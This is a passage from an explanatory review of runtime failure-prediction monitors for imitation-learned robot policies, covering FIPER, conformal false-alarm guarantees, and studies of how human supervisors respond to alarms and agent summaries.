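A long lead time isn't necessarily good, because an alarm that goes off near the start of every run will have a long lead time whenever the run fails. In the study's tests with the black rectangle where the robot paused during warnings, the monitor with the longest lead time, 430 steps, had an AUROC of only 0.57. The best monitor had a lead time of 182 steps and an AUROC of 0.82.

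### Requiring two signs of trouble

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tries to reduce false alarms by combining two signals. Its method, FIPER, also monitors policies that learned by imitation, and it needs no examples of failure:

1. Measure how unfamiliar the camera image is. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to match its outputs on images from successful runs. The mismatch between them tends to be larger on unfamiliar images.
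2. Draw many possible movements from the policy, sort the positions they would reach into bins, and calculate the entropy for each future step.
3. Add up each score over the most recent steps, so that one odd image is less likely to cause an alarm.
4. Raise an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds.

The entropy score stays relatively low when the agent has a few equally good routes. If half the sampled movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and each group falls in one bin, the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples spread evenly over eight bins, it is 3 bits.

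The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). It caught 92% of failures, raising the alarm on average 30% of the way through the maximum run length, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. The researchers reported each method's results using the settings that worked best on the test runs, so all these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

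Many of the test runs failed, which made correct alarms more common than they would be with a reliable robot. If only one run in 100 failed and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of FIPER's alarms would be correct.

One earlier method adds up scores from the start of the run. This can improve accuracy but delays the alarm, because the total partly measures how long the run has lasted.

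### What a conformal threshold guarantees

FIPER's best results used a threshold that doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, but the paper also tests conformal thresholds, which do. The simplest kind is based on ranking successful runs. Suppose a designer records the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 46th lowest. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8%.

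This limit applies to the whole run, not to each step. It also holds when FIPER requires both signals, because two signals can't both be above their thresholds more often than either one is. But it covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never went off would also satisfy it.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
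| Both signals | Set separately for each step, no guarantee | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals | Conformal, varies over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signals | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The alarm times are percentages of the maximum run length. The first threshold has no guarantee because every step is another chance for a false alarm. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent steps, 64% of successful runs would have at least one. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower.

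The conformal guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. A corridor robot whose threshold was set using runs on dry floors would have no guarantee on an oily one. The researchers averaged their results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%, but the conformal thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs when FIPER required both signals. They attribute the excess to test runs with changed objects and positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same successful runs to train the unfamiliarity detector and set the thresholds, although the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

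Having too few successful runs can make the guarantee impossible. With ten, even a threshold set at the highest score leaves a 1 in 11 chance that a new successful run will exceed it. The researchers had only ten for each real task, so they could meet a false-alarm target of 10% but not one of 9% or lower.

The right choice from the table depends on the consequences of mistakes. The paper suggests that earlier warnings may justify more false alarms in robot-assisted surgery. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm, so waiting for stronger evidence may be better.

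### Whether people can use the warning

Even a correct alarm is useful only if the response to it helps. In an experiment for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in after progress had stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, according to the action values of a fully trained policy. Many interventions therefore gave no immediate benefit, which makes frequent false alarms harder to justify.

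A program can sometimes respond to a warning instead of a person. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses estimated action values to detect when a robot is getting stuck during training, then guides it toward promising situations from past human interventions. The paper reports more successes with fewer human interventions. It also concludes that slow, unproductive exploration is a bigger problem in this kind of training than catastrophic failure, so the result may not apply to tasks where one mistake is irreversible.

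People may also start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong (the "cry wolf" effect). Robohub's *building better trust between humans and machines* describes an experiment in which people keep four drones level while looking for threats in photographs, helped by either a yes-or-no alarm or one that indicates how likely a threat is. The article predicts, but does not show, that the second kind will reduce the effect.

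Too many highlights on a screen can cause a similar problem. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes a drone display where a wind-speed warning could distract a supervisor from noticing that a rotor has recovered. In the paper, a program learns to highlight only what the supervisor probably doesn't know yet, based on a simulation of where they are looking. The evidence so far is a preliminary assessment of the program's choices.

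Huang and colleagues and Sequeira and Gervasio test a different use of these signals: picking out moments that help people judge an agent. In Huang and colleagues' Pong study, participants mostly said they would take control in the two situations they considered critical, and not in the other four. Almost half of those who had seen the program act correctly in similar critical situations still chose to take over, though they tended to do so less often than people who knew only that the program won 95% of its games. Showing critical moments may therefore reduce unnecessary interventions, but many remain.

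Sequeira and Gervasio analysed responses from 77 people who watched clips of three agents playing Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One agent played well, one saw cars from too far away and became overcautious, and one had learned to avoid the river no matter what. The researchers made eleven kinds of video summary, based on signals such as how certain the agent was, how highly it valued its situation and how often it had been in that situation. Participants judged where each agent needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

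No kind of summary worked for every agent. When people saw only moments of uncertainty or low value, they underestimated the best agent. Clips of only high-value or confident moments could also mislead them. Mixing common and rare situations worked fairly well overall, but a video with one clip of every type led to poor judgments, perhaps because it was confusing. No summary made it clear that the third agent's main problem was that it didn't jump onto the logs in the river.

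Participants were about equally confident in their answers whichever kind of summary they saw, even though their accuracy varied a lot. A supervisor who has seen a misleading selection of moments may therefore not realise that it is misleading.

Neither study tested a live alarm. The Pong participants answered yes-or-no questions about six chosen situations. The Frogger participants could replay the clips as often as they liked and did not know that the players were programs. The Frogger summaries did not use the gap between the best and worst action values, so they provide no evidence about riskiness. Neither experiment measured how quickly people respond to a warning, whether their response prevents the failure, or how long they keep paying attention when most warnings are false.
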